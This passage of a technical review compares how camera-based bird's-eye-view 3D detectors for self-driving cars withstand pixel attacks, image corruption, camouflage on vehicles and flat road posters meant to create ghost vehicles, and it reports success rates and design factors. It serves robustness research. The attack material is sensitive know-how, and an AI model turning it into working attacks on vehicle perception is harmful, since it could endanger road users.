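Training may also explain part of the advantage. In Xie and colleagues' tests, BEVDet and BEVDepth had been trained on a sample that showed rare classes more often, while the monocular detectors had not. The same kind of training raised DETR3D's average NDS under attack by about 11%.

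Calculating how much each detector lost under attack is also risky in this study. Xie and colleagues measured the unattacked scores on the full validation set and the attacked scores on nuScenes-mini, so part of any difference comes from the change of data. Comparing the attacked scores with one another is safer, though small gaps are unreliable on such a small subset.

### How NDS can hide a collapse

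Xie and colleagues also ran AutoPGD, a stronger variant of the PGD attack, this time without reporting class labels and positions separately. Under this attack, DETR3D's mAP was 0.0522, and its average errors were 0.942 for position, 0.515 for size, 1.007 for heading, 1.234 for speed and 0.431 for attribute.

In the NDS formula these errors earn 0.058, 0.485, 0, 0 and 0.569, which add up to 1.112. Five times the mAP adds 0.261:

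NDS = 1/10 × (0.261 + 1.112) = 0.137

About four fifths of this score comes from box quality, and nearly all of that comes from the sizes and attributes of the few objects DETR3D still found. Its heading and speed errors were at the maximum the benchmark counts. PETR scored even lower, with an mAP of 0.9%, but still had an NDS of 8.8%.

This affects how to read Zhu and colleagues' comparison of DETR3D and BEVFormer. With ten steps and a budget of 1, DETR3D had 1.8% mAP and 15.9% NDS, and BEVFormer had 1.6% and 11.7%. Both models detected almost nothing, so the four-point gap in NDS mostly reflects the quality of a few remaining boxes. The scores at a budget of 0.1 are more informative. DETR3D had 19.5% mAP and 29.6% NDS, and BEVFormer had 15.7% and 26.6%.

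### Accidental damage to the images

Fog, motion blur and faulty cameras also degrade images, but nobody chooses these changes to do the most harm. Zhu and colleagues tested the same detectors on 12 kinds of simulated damage at medium strength, covering three kinds of noise, four of blur and five digital distortions, such as heavy compression and altered contrast. The table shows the average mAP for each group, calculated from their scores, and the share of the original mAP that each detector kept over all 12.

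| Detector | Unaltered | Noise | Blur | Digital | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 27% |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 21.2 | 46% |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 5.1 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 52% |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 29.9 | 62% |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 32.8 | 64% |

BEV models were more robust than their non-BEV counterparts to blur and digital distortion, but less robust to deliberate attacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the greater robustness to the way the BEV map combines spatial information from all the cameras. BEVDet and BEVDepth had a large advantage over FCOS3D, though random changes to their training images may have contributed to it. BEVFormer had a small advantage over DETR3D.

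Missing cameras gave a similar result. With three of the six cameras blanked, BEVFormer kept a higher NDS than DETR3D for objects where camera views overlapped, but it had also started higher. Both models lost about 18% of their NDS with one choice of cameras and just over 21% with the other.

Simulated damage only approximates bad conditions, so Zhu and colleagues also split the real nuScenes recordings by time of day and weather. Rain made little difference. At night BEVFormer kept 54% of its daytime mAP, DETR3D and FCOS3D about 46%, and BEVDet and BEVDepth about 40%. BEVDet and BEVDepth, the BEV models that estimate depth, lost more in real darkness than the monocular detector FCOS3D, although they had coped better with most of the simulated damage.

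The largest benchmark of accidental damage is RoboBEV, which Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, extended to 33 models. It applies eight kinds of damage to the nuScenes validation images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, dead cameras and lost frames. Each comes at three strengths, for a total of 866,736 images. For each kind of damage, the resilience rate measures how much of a detector's score survives:

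resilience rate = (sum of NDS at the three strengths) / (3 × NDS on unaltered images)

On average over the eight kinds, DETR3D kept 70.8% of its normal NDS, BEVFormer-base 60.4%, BEVDepth 56.8% and a BEVDet with a ResNet-50 encoder 51.8%. In snow, DETR3D kept 45.3% and this BEVDet 16.6%. Xie, Kong and colleagues conclude that models without a depth estimate are more robust.

BEVFormer's result in RoboBEV seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found BEVFormer slightly steadier than DETR3D. Even under motion blur, which both studies tested, BEVFormer kept a larger share of its NDS than DETR3D in Zhu and colleagues' test but a smaller share in RoboBEV. The studies simulated blur differently, and RoboBEV averages three strengths, so the ranking may depend on exactly how the images are degraded.

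RoboBEV helps isolate the map's effect because it includes a version of BEVFormer-base that doesn't use past frames. That version kept 69.3% of its NDS on damaged input, almost the same share as DETR3D, which has no map. The map therefore made little difference to the share kept. The full BEVFormer-base and DETR3D also had similar scores on damaged input, although BEVFormer-base scored more than nine points higher on clean input.

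The image encoder mattered as well. In simulated darkness, BEVDet kept only 12.1% of its NDS with a Swin-Tiny encoder and 29.2% with a ResNet-50, although both versions use the same kind of map.

Xie, Kong and colleagues checked whether their simulated damage resembles real conditions. They trained FCOS3D on daytime recordings and tested it at night, where its NDS was 8.5%. Adding simulated damage to the training images raised the night score to 12.5%. The improvement suggests the simulations capture some of what changes at night, but the score remained far below the 38.7% the detector scored by day.

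*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, 2023) offers a wider benchmark, with 27 kinds of camera and lidar corruption, because tests with only a few simple kinds may be unrealistic. Training alone can also change robustness. Chung, An and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, removed random parts of the camera-only model Fast-BEV, retrained several of these reduced copies and averaged them into one model. This improved its robustness to corruption by up to 33.8% without extra data or slower operation. A difference in robustness between two published detectors may therefore come from their training.

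### Searching for the worst ordinary-looking change

Some image changes fall between accident and attack because they could occur naturally but someone has chosen them for their effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues searched for such changes in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (AAAI 2025). They altered colours, scaled and shifted the images by up to 10%, or added motion blur, with separate settings for each of the six cameras.

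The search was black-box. It used the boxes the detector returned for each setting to choose the next, with up to 2,500 tries per frame. This suits testing detectors in advance, because an attacker facing a moving car would not have thousands of tries on the same frame.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the search with two controls on five frames. PETR with a ResNet-50 encoder correctly detected an average of 38.4 objects in the unaltered images. It detected about 36 under motion blur at a fixed extreme setting, 23.6 under the most damaging of 2,000 random settings and 21.4 under the setting found by the search. Most of the damage beyond the fixed setting therefore came from trying many settings, and the search method added a little more. Testing only the fixed setting would have made PETR look almost unaffected.

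They then ran the search against ten models that count as BEV in the broad sense, using the nuScenes-mini validation set. The table gives mAP in percent for five of the versions they tested. PolarFormer describes the scene by direction and distance from the car instead of using a square grid.

| Detector | Unaltered | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (no map) | 31.3 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
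| PETR, ResNet-50 (no map) | 29.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| BEVFormer-base, single frame | 31.9 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 14.9 | 22.9 |
| BEVDet | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DETR3D and single-frame BEVFormer performed almost equally at first and stayed close, except under colour changes, where DETR3D did better. PETR, which like DETR3D has no map, did much worse than either, so having a map doesn't predict the outcome here. The study includes no monocular detector, so it can't show whether multi-camera detectors as a group are weaker than monocular ones.

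BEVDet's result is the most extreme, with mAP and NDS both exactly zero for three quite different kinds of change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the random image changes in its training may have made it less reliable, and they contrast its failure with its considerable resistance to natural damage in RoboBEV. But BEVDet was among the least resistant models in RoboBEV's own scores. Exact zeros for such different changes are odd enough that a fault in the test set-up is also possible. Another group would need to repeat the result before it could count as evidence against BEV maps.

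Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on the full validation set. To save computation, they searched only two frames in each scene and reused the settings on the frames that followed, much as a badly adjusted camera would affect a whole drive. The small BEVFormer, using past frames as normal, scored 37.0% mAP on unaltered images. Scaling and shifting reduced this to 25.8% with the most harmful of five random settings for each frame. The settings from the search reduced it to 18.1%, which shows that settings found on one frame can also do harm on later ones.

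### Attacks and accidents in the same test

Zhuo and colleagues' 2026 study is the most recent to compare accidental damage with pixel attacks. They tested four map-building models on seven kinds of accidental damage and three attacks, each at three strengths. Three of the models build on lift-splat, and the fourth is BEVFormer.

In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, BEVFormer-base scored an NDS of 51.8% on unaltered images, 28.2% under a PGD attack, 30.0% under random noise and 26.7% in simulated darkness. The attack lowered the score about as much as darkness did, but the effect depends on the strength of the attack. Zhu and colleagues' ten-step attack, at the same budgets as Zhuo and colleagues used (1, 2 and 4), left a smaller BEVFormer with an average of about 8.5%. Zhuo and colleagues describe their attacks as aimed at the marking of vehicles on the map, which may make them less effective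 against detection and could explain the difference.

In that marking task, the lift-splat model's IoU fell from 33.0% to between 8.1% and 10.7% under all ten kinds of damage, even simple brightening. These scores are too similar to tell which kind harms it most. Over the five kinds of damage that Zhuo and colleagues report together (two attacks, fog, brightening and lost frames), BEVFormer kept half of its IoU and the three lift-splat models kept between 28% and 38%. BEV models can thus differ considerably, so a finding about one may not hold for them in general.

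## How depth estimates and past frames change the effect of an attack

Besides the BEV map, these detectors differ in how they estimate distance and whether they use earlier frames, and both choices change how much an attack harms them.

### More accurate depth estimates

Xie and colleagues compared BEVDet with BEVDepth, which learns its depth estimates from lidar measurements. With a ResNet-50 encoder, BEVDet averaged 10.7% NDS under white-box attacks and BEVDepth averaged 14.9%, a relative gain of 39.6%. The table gives NDS for each kind of attack with this encoder, and the relative gain for both encoders they tested.

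| Attack | BEVDet | BEVDepth | Gain, ResNet-50 | Gain, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, class labels | 8.1 | 13.4 | 66% | 28% |
| Pixels, positions | 12.4 | 16.3 | 31% | 20% |
| Patches, class labels | 11.0 | 13.4 | 22% | 11% |
| Patches, positions | 15.6 | 18.9 | 21% | 12% |

The average gain falls to 21% with the larger encoder. With pixel perturbations, the gain is larger for attacks on class labels than for attacks on positions. This is odd if BEVDepth does better only because it puts features at the right distance, which should help most against attacks on positions.

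Xie and colleagues write that the two models differ only in their depth estimation module. But BEVDepth also takes in the camera parameters and has extra layers after lifting, so the 39.6% measures the combined effect of these changes. To support their explanation, Xie and colleagues show depth maps in which BEVDepth's estimates look clearly better than BEVDet's, but they don't report how much an attack changes either model's estimates.

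The gain also depends on the strength of the attack. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, BEVDepth led BEVDet by 3.2 NDS points on unaltered images. Under ten-step pixel attacks, the lead grew to 3.6 points at a budget of 0.1 and 5.6 at 0.2, then shrank to 0.8 at 0.5 and 0.2 at 1. BEVDepth's better depth estimates therefore helped against weak perturbations but hardly at all against stronger ones. Xie and colleagues averaged over attacks of 1 to 50 steps, and the weaker attacks probably account for much of their 39.6%.

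Their second comparison is between two monocular detectors, PGD-Det and FCOS3D. PGD-Det estimates depth better, partly by using the relations between objects in the same image, and its NDS under attack averaged 14.4%, against 13.4% for FCOS3D. Xie and colleagues say the improvement is consistent across all types of attack, which is true of mAP but not of NDS. The two detectors had the same NDS under pixel attacks on positions, and PGD-Det did worse under patches aimed at class labels (11.3% against 12.3%). This is weaker evidence for the value of good depth estimates than the comparison of BEVDet and BEVDepth.

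### Detectors that estimate no depth

DETR3D, which does not estimate depth, had the highest average NDS under attack of the single-frame models in Xie and colleagues' study. It scored 17.6%, or 19.5% when it was trained on rare classes more often, as BEVDepth was.

This is consistent with the finding that better depth estimates help. BEVDet and BEVDepth use estimated depth to place image features in the bird's-eye view, so an attack can harm them by changing the estimate, and a more accurate estimate may be harder to change. DETR3D has no depth distribution to corrupt, but an attacker can still disturb the image features it uses to infer distance indirectly.

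But leaving out the depth estimate is not enough to make a detector robust. PETR with a ResNet-50 encoder doesn't estimate depth either, and it scored 11.9%, lower than BEVDepth. The single-frame BEVFormer-base scored 15.9%. Under pixel attacks on positions, BEVDepth scored higher than both PETR and BEVFormer-base but not DETR3D.

DETR3D's lead also depends on the attack. Under AutoPGD, it scored 13.7%, below FCOS3D (15.6%) and PGD-Det (17.0%). With Zhu and colleagues' 5% patches, which stayed on each object throughout a scene, it kept 28.3%, compared with 17.7% for BEVDepth.

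Image size may explain some of DETR3D's advantage over BEVDepth. DETR3D used images with about eight times as many pixels, and Zhu and colleagues found that larger images made BEVDet and BEVDepth harder to attack. DETR3D also has no bird's-eye-view map, so comparing it with BEVDepth doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

A controlled test would keep the encoder, image size, training schedule and detection head the same and change only how the detector handles distance. The BEVDepth paper describes versions that add lidar training, the camera parameters and the extra layers one at a time, so a study could attack each version and measure its depth error before and after the attack. Attacking a version that uses true lidar depth would show how much harm remains when the attack can't move the features. To test detectors without a depth estimate, a study could compare the lift-splat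 and lookup versions in the BEVFormer paper, which share an encoder and a head. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran such a test.

### Clean past frames and attacked ones

A detector that fuses past frames has a second source of information about each object. Whether this helps under attack depends on what the earlier frames contain. For BEVDet4D and a two-frame version of BEVDepth, Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame and left the earlier one clean. For BEVFormer, they attacked every frame and recalculated the attack each time. The table also includes results from Zhu and colleagues' patches, which covered 5% of each object and kept the same pattern throughout the scene. The scores are NDS in percent.

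| Detector | What the attack changes | Without past frames | With past frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | current frame only | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| BEVDepth | current frame only | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| BEVFormer-base | every frame, recalculated | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| BEVFormer-small | every frame, recalculated | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| BEVDet | every frame, same pattern | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| BEVFormer (Zhu and colleagues' version) | every frame, same pattern | 30.3 | 35.0 |

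Under attack, clean past frames raised NDS by nearly half for both depth-based detectors. Most of this gain came from more accurate boxes rather than from finding more objects. BEVDet's mAP rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, which accounts for 0.7 points of its 5.2-point NDS gain. For BEVDepth, the rise in mAP accounts for 1.4 of 6.5 points. Better speed estimates probably account for much of the rest, as they do on unaltered images.

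With every frame under attack, BEVFormer-base did slightly worse with memory than without it. The difference was only 1.4 points, on a small subset of nuScenes, and mAP hardly changed (8.5% with memory, 8.3% without). BEVFormer-small did better with memory, but its single-frame version was already a poor detector, with an NDS of 26.2% on unaltered images against 47.9% with memory. These results suggest that memory no longer reliably helps when an attacker can recalculate the attack for every frame, but they don't show that memory generally makes a detector weaker.

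The two cases also involve different detectors. BEVFormer fuses its maps with attention, while BEVDet4D stacks them, and this difference could explain part of the contrast. Running both kinds of attack on the same detector would show whether it does.

### How errors build up in BEVFormer

Xie and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on BEVFormer, though they measured only the error in its map features. They say that errors accumulate under continuous attack, but the error rose only from the first frame to the third and then stayed roughly level.

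A simple model shows why the error might level off. Suppose the attack adds an error a to each new map and a share w of the old map's error carries over. The error then settles at

a / (1 − w)

If a = 0.16, the error that Xie and colleagues measured when they attacked only one frame, and w = 1/3, the error under continuous attack would settle at 0.24. This is close to the average of 0.25 that they measured from the third frame on. Errors in a real neural network don't simply add up like this, so the model is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a detector with short memory carries forward limited damage.

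If the earlier maps are clean, the same carried-over share brings in correct features instead. Neither BEVFormer nor BEVDet4D separately checks whether a past frame is trustworthy. *RCT-AD* (2026), which describes a driving model with its own memory, notes that most methods for combining frames focus on how to include the past and don't always consider how reliable each observation is.

### Patterns that stay the same through a scene

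Zhu and colleagues' scene-long patches also appear in every frame, but detectors that use past frames did better against them. With the largest patches, at 10%, BEVFormer kept an NDS of 29.0% and DETR3D 23.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's higher score to its use of past frames.

The comparison with DETR3D is weak evidence for this, because BEVFormer led by 5.7 points on unaltered images and by 5.8 with the patches. The single-frame BEVFormer also beat DETR3D at the 5% patch size, by 30.3% to 28.3%. Comparing each detector with its own single-frame version is better. Past frames added 4.8 points for BEVDet and 4.7 for BEVFormer under attack, compared with about eight and seven on unaltered images, so they still helped, but by less.

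Memory helped here but did not help BEVFormer-base in Xie and colleagues' test, probably because the attacker here has less freedom. An attack recalculated for every frame can do as much harm as possible each time, so every map in memory is badly damaged. A fixed pattern has to work at every distance and angle from which the car sees it, so it will work less well in some frames, and those frames leave usable features in memory.

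### Newer tests with objects fixed in place

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, separated the effect of the past frames from that of the current one. They digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and kept it at one spot on the road while the car moved. Using full knowledge of the model, they altered the cone's colours to make BEVFormer miss it. The test covered 181 placements in which all three of the study's detectors had recognised the plain cone. BEVFormer used 17 to 22 earlier frames each time.

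The measure is BEVFormer's highest confidence in a traffic cone within 1 m of the true position. An attempt succeeded if this confidence fell below 0.3. For the second and third rows, Cui and colleagues changed only the earlier images, not the current one.

| Cone in the current frame | Cone in earlier frames | Confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 0.79 | – |
| altered | plain | 0.24 | 71% |
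| altered | altered | 0.10 | 86% |

Past frames showing the plain cone protected BEVFormer in some cases, but the altered current image alone caused about four fifths of the total loss of confidence. Random colour changes that made the cone look equally different left the confidence at 0.82, so the unusual appearance wasn't what hid it. Cui and colleagues did not run BEVFormer without its memory, so their result shows that altered past frames do more harm than clean ones, but not whether a detector would do better with no past frames.

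The effect also changed with distance. With a version of the cone prepared for several viewing angles, confidence was 0.07 at 6.5 m and 0.60 at 10 m. This fits the idea that a fixed pattern leaves some frames nearly undamaged. The study used only digital images and a single cone design.

*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested an object that stands beside vehicles and disrupts their detection. The object stays in one place across the frames that a detector combines. The test first records which vehicles the detector finds when a plain grey cylinder stands beside them. The success rate is the share of those vehicles that the detector misses when the altered object replaces the cylinder. A vehicle counts as detected if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least a set amount.

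At an overlap of 0.3, BEVDet lost 45.4% of vehicles and BEVDet4D, which has the same encoder and image size, lost 43.8%. At the stricter overlap of 0.7, BEVDet4D did slightly worse, losing 58.6% against BEVDet's 55.5%. One extra frame therefore gave almost no protection when the object was in both frames. BEVFormer lost only 24.5% of vehicles at an overlap of 0.3, but it also has a larger encoder and larger images, so its longer memory may not be the reason.

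### Which setting is closer to the road

A pattern on a parked van or a roadside object stays in view as the car approaches, so nearly every past frame that shows the van or object also shows the pattern. A car travelling at 10 m/s takes three seconds to get from 40 m to 10 m away, which is six half-second intervals between labelled nuScenes frames. This kind of attack is closest to Zhu and colleagues' scene-long patches, Li and colleagues' object and the third row of Cui and colleagues' test.

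Xie and colleagues' clean past frames show the same car half a second earlier without any attack. That could happen if someone tampered with the images partway through a drive, but a printed pattern doesn't appear on a car between one frame and the next. When a vehicle with such a pattern comes out from behind a lorry, the earlier frames are clean, but they don't show the vehicle, so they give the detector little to use. The gain of nearly half in NDS is therefore a poor estimate of how much past frames would protect a car from an object on the road.

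Their continuous attack, by contrast, is too pessimistic, since nobody can reprint a pattern for every frame. The tests with fixed patterns suggest that using past frames helps moderately at best, and Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from the single extra frame in BEVDet4D. Past frames also give only partial protection against accidental damage. When Zhuo and colleagues added noise to the images, two ways of fusing past maps raised the IoU for vehicles from 15.5% to 20.2% and 22.3%, still well below the 33.0% that the model reaches on clean images.

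The newer studies still attack detectors from 2021 and 2022. Cui and colleagues test one camera-only detector, BEVFormer, and Li and colleagues mainly test BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer. Neither study includes SOLOFusion, which uses 17 frames, or StreamPETR, which stores object queries instead of a map. A longer memory would include more views from far away, where a pattern fills fewer pixels. A memory of object queries keeps only the most confident ones, so if a pattern hides an object for a few frames, the memory might drop it permanently.

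## Physical objects that hide vehicles or create false ones

Attacks with physical objects are the most plausible for an outsider because they need no access to the car's electronics. Some studies try to hide vehicles from the detector, which could lead a car to drive into one. Others try to create ghost vehicles, which could make a car brake hard or change lanes for no reason. Wang, He and colleagues note that hiding a vehicle usually requires access to that vehicle, while creating a ghost does not.

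In much of this work, researchers digitally add an object to recorded or simulated images, drawing it as a camera would see it. Only a few have printed a pattern and photographed it, in smaller tests with fewer controls.

### Why a physical test is harder than a digital one

An attacker who alters image files can choose every pixel value separately for each camera and frame. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* describes the assumption that attackers have this control as often unrealistic for deployed systems. A real object has one fixed pattern, which has to mislead the detector however it appears in the images.

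Distance alone can erase the fine parts of a pattern. The nuScenes front camera has a calibrated focal length of about 1,266 pixels, so a panel 1.5 m high is about 190 pixels tall at 10 m and 47 at 40 m. BEVDet then shrinks the images to 44% of their size, which leaves about 84 and 21 pixels. At that size, a detail 5 cm across covers 2.8 pixels at 10 m and only 0.7 at 40 m.

The viewing angle also changes as the car drives past, and two cameras can see the same object from slightly different positions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack Against Vision-Based BEV Space 3D Object Detection* that 3D detectors are harder to attack than 2D ones because of these changes in viewpoint. According to *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, most physical attacks work only on simple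 surfaces such as stop signs and don't work reliably from many directions on a shape as complex as a vehicle.

Researchers approximate these conditions by making the inserted object 3D-consistent, so that it looks as a real object would from every camera and in every frame. The camera calibration gives the correct perspective. Occlusion is harder because the software must work out which parts of the scene should cover the object. Leaving occlusion out makes an attack look stronger than it is. In the SABER study, Li, Xiang and colleagues placed an altered object beside vehicles. BEVFormer lost 40.5% of vehicles when nothing in the scene could cover the object, and 24.5% when nearer objects could.

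Digital tests only partly capture the errors that printing and lighting add. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and Li, Xiang and colleagues blame this for most of the gap between their digital and printed results.

### Hiding vehicles in altered images

Zhu and colleagues tested 3D-consistent patches that kept the same pattern throughout a scene. At the 5% size, BEVDet's mAP fell from 29.2% to 3.8% and BEVFormer's from 37.0% to 18.8%. However, the researchers had full knowledge of the detector, gave every object its own patch, and calculated the patches from the same recorded drive they tested them on. Nobody could prepare a real street this way. Zhu and colleagues also report no test with a plain patch, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from covering part of each object.

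In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) left the other vehicles unchanged and inserted an extra car whose surface pattern was meant to make the detector miss everything around it. They rendered the car with a neural radiance field, a network that stores an object's shape and colours and can show it from any viewpoint. They made the pattern on the nuScenes training scenes and tested it on the validation scenes, with the car at random positions and angles. The attack therefore didn't require knowing the scene in advance, although the main tests assumed full knowledge of the detector.

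The six detectors that Li, Lian and Chen tested lost between 43% and 61% of their mAP. The monocular FCOS3D and the map-building BEVDet both lost 57%, and the researchers conclude that the two types of detector are similarly robust. As a control for BEVDet, they inserted the same car with an ordinary surface. BEVDet's mAP was 30.7% on the unaltered images, 23.4% with the ordinary car and 13.2% with the patterned one.

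The ordinary car lowers the detector's score for two reasons, both of which Li, Lian and Chen acknowledge. It blocks the view of other objects, and the benchmark doesn't list it as a true object, so correctly detecting it counts as a false detection. The 10.2-point difference between the patterned car and this control is only a rough measure of the pattern's effect, because the patterned car often hides itself too. That removes some of the false detections that lower the control's score, so the pattern may have harmed the detection of other objects more than the difference suggests.

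The attack transferred well from FCOS3D to BEVDet, even after allowing for the control. BEVDet scored 23.4% on the ordinary car, 14.8% with a pattern made on FCOS3D and 13.2% with its own pattern. The FCOS3D pattern therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, and BEVDet's own pattern lowered it by 10.2. The study gives no such control for the other detectors.

Li, Lian and Chen also write that DETR3D seems more resilient than the other detectors, possibly because it reads the image features at only a few points. Under patterns made on other detectors, DETR3D kept the highest mAP, between 17.0% and 21.2%, but it also had the highest mAP without them. It lost 39% to 51% of its original mAP, while the small BEVFormer lost 30% to 46%.

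Later work by Li, Xiang and colleagues criticises *Adv3D* for pasting the car onto the images without correct occlusion or perspective. They add that putting two random cars into each view blocks so much of the scene that the detector does badly even before an attack. Li, Lian and Chen concede that the light on the inserted car doesn't match its surroundings and that people can easily notice the pattern. Their real-world evidence is a supplementary video, without a measured success rate.

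SABER uses a smaller object and handles both perspective and occlusion. Li, Xiang and colleagues made one pattern for each detector on the nuScenes training scenes, again with full knowledge of the detector, and tested it on the whole validation set. The control was a plain grey cylinder in the same places. The table gives mAP in percent. Its last column gives the share of vehicles lost at an overlap of 0.3, compared with the grey cylinder.

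| Detector | Unaltered | Grey object | Altered object | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 30.9 | 27.5 | 16.0 | 45.4% |
| BEVDet4D | 31.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 43.8% |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 24.5% |
| GeoBEV | 43.0 | 39.1 | 22.6 | 44.7% |

GeoBEV is the most informative addition because it is newer than the detectors in most attack studies and learns its depth estimates from lidar. It started with a much higher mAP than BEVDet, but both lost 42% of their mAP when the altered object replaced the grey one. Better depth estimates gave no visible protection in this test, although BEVDepth's had seemed to help against weak pixel perturbations.

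A lost vehicle may still have a box, only in the wrong place. If the predicted box has the right size and heading but lies a distance s too far forward or back, its overlap with the true box of length L is

overlap = (L − s) / (L + s)

For a car 4.5 m long, a position error of 1.5 m reduces the overlap to 0.5, and an error of 2.4 m reduces it to 0.3. The losses in the table therefore include vehicles that the detector missed completely and others that it placed a few metres away. At 0.7, the strictest threshold that Li, Xiang and colleagues report, an error of only 0.8 m would count as a loss.

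The number of objects matters more for interpreting the results, because the tests used 15 altered objects at a time, far more than anyone is likely to leave on a street. In a separate test with a single object at a random position, BEVDet's mAP was 30.0% with the grey version and 24.3% with the altered one, and the detector lost 17.5% of vehicles. That test is more realistic, but it still did not account for occlusion.

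Li, Xiang and colleagues also tested whether a pattern made on one detector works on another, again without occlusion. A pattern made on BEVFormer reduced BEVDet's mAP by 29% compared with the grey object, while BEVDet's own pattern reduced it by 51%. BEVFormer's mAP fell by 17% with the pattern made on BEVDet and by 51% with its own. An attacker who doesn't know which type of detector a car uses would therefore do much less damage on average, though still more than the grey object.

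### Printed patterns around real vehicles

Li, Xiang and colleagues also printed a pattern for BEVDet and put it on a real cylinder. They had no car with six cameras, so they moved one camera on a tripod through six positions to imitate the usual arrangement. They photographed the scene first with a plain grey cylinder beside a vehicle and then with the printed one in the same place.

Their evidence from this test is a set of pictures. In some, the box around the nearby vehicle moves or disappears when the printed cylinder replaces the grey one. In others, BEVDet falsely detects an extra car or mistakes the cylinder for two pedestrians. Li, Xiang and colleagues give no success rate, so their test shows that such errors can happen in the real world but not how often. One camera took the six pictures in turn, so something else in the scene, such as the light, could also have changed between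 them.

Lyu and colleagues ran the most substantial physical test of hiding a vehicle, wrapping a full-size Audi in printed camouflage made in a simulator to fool BEVFormer-base. They used the same test as for CNCA, the earlier camouflage for 2D detectors, with 150 samples per version of the car from six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. The attack again counts as successful if a detector found the car in normal paint but not in camouflage, at an overlap of at least 0.5.

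| Detector | CNCA | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to make the new camouflage) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50, trained on rare classes more often | 35.0% | 42.1% |

Lyu and colleagues' camouflage had an average success rate of 51.2% on the three detectors they hadn't used to make it, compared with 35.8% for CNCA. This is stronger evidence than the pictures from the SABER test, because it covers a real car, a realistic camera arrangement and detectors the attacker hadn't used. BEVDet is a harder test of transfer than BEVFormer-small, which is a smaller version of the model that Lyu and colleagues attacked.

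Training can also change the outcome substantially. The two BEVDet detectors in the table share a design and an encoder, but the new camouflage succeeded 64.4% of the time against one and 42.1% against the other. With 150 samples, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, even if every sample is independent. The 7.1-point difference between the two camouflages in the last row could therefore be chance, but the gaps of 17 to 22 points in the other rows are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

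As with CNCA, the rate counts misplaced boxes as well as missing ones. Without a random pattern as a control, it is unclear how much of the 51.2% comes from the car just looking strange. CNCA can't serve as that control because it was designed to fool detectors.

A camouflage can hide a vehicle from one viewpoint and do nothing from another. Lyu and colleagues tested BEVFormer-base on a camouflaged car in a simulator at 24 combinations of distance and direction, with 40 samples for each. The average precision ranged from 0.001, where the detector almost never found the car, to 0.641, slightly above its overall score of 0.618 for the car in normal paint. For the physical test, they report only one rate for each detector, so the results don't show whether the real car stayed hidden throughout an approach.

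In the simulator, the camouflage also worked on models that mark vehicles on a map, though Lyu and colleagues had not used these models to make it. Intersection over union for vehicles fell from 0.509 to 0.253 for Lift-Splat-Shoot and from 0.609 to 0.307 for Cross View Transformer. BEVFormer-tiny had the smallest drop of the eight models, from 0.514 to 0.381. Lyu and colleagues list as limits that the printed pattern deforms on the car's curved surface, that real light differs from simulated light, and that each camouflage fits only one shape of vehicle.

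### Flat posters that create ghost vehicles

The studies above count objects that a detector loses. Ghost objects need a different measure because they have no ground-truth box to compare with. Two attacks lay posters flat on the road, aiming to make the detector report a vehicle there. The 2025 poster by Wang, Li and colleagues has a vivid abstract pattern that people can easily see, while the later AdvRoad posters, by Wang, He and colleagues, look like patches of road surface.

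Wang, He and colleagues tested both on the same six detectors, with full knowledge of each detector. For AdvRoad they used 1,000 nuScenes validation frames and two attempts per frame. Success again means that the detector reports an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The three controls were no poster, a poster with a random pattern, and a poster showing a photograph of a real vehicle. The table gives the success rates in percent.

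| Detector | No poster | Random poster | Vehicle photo | AdvRoad | 2025 poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 86.9 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 82.6 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 83.9 |

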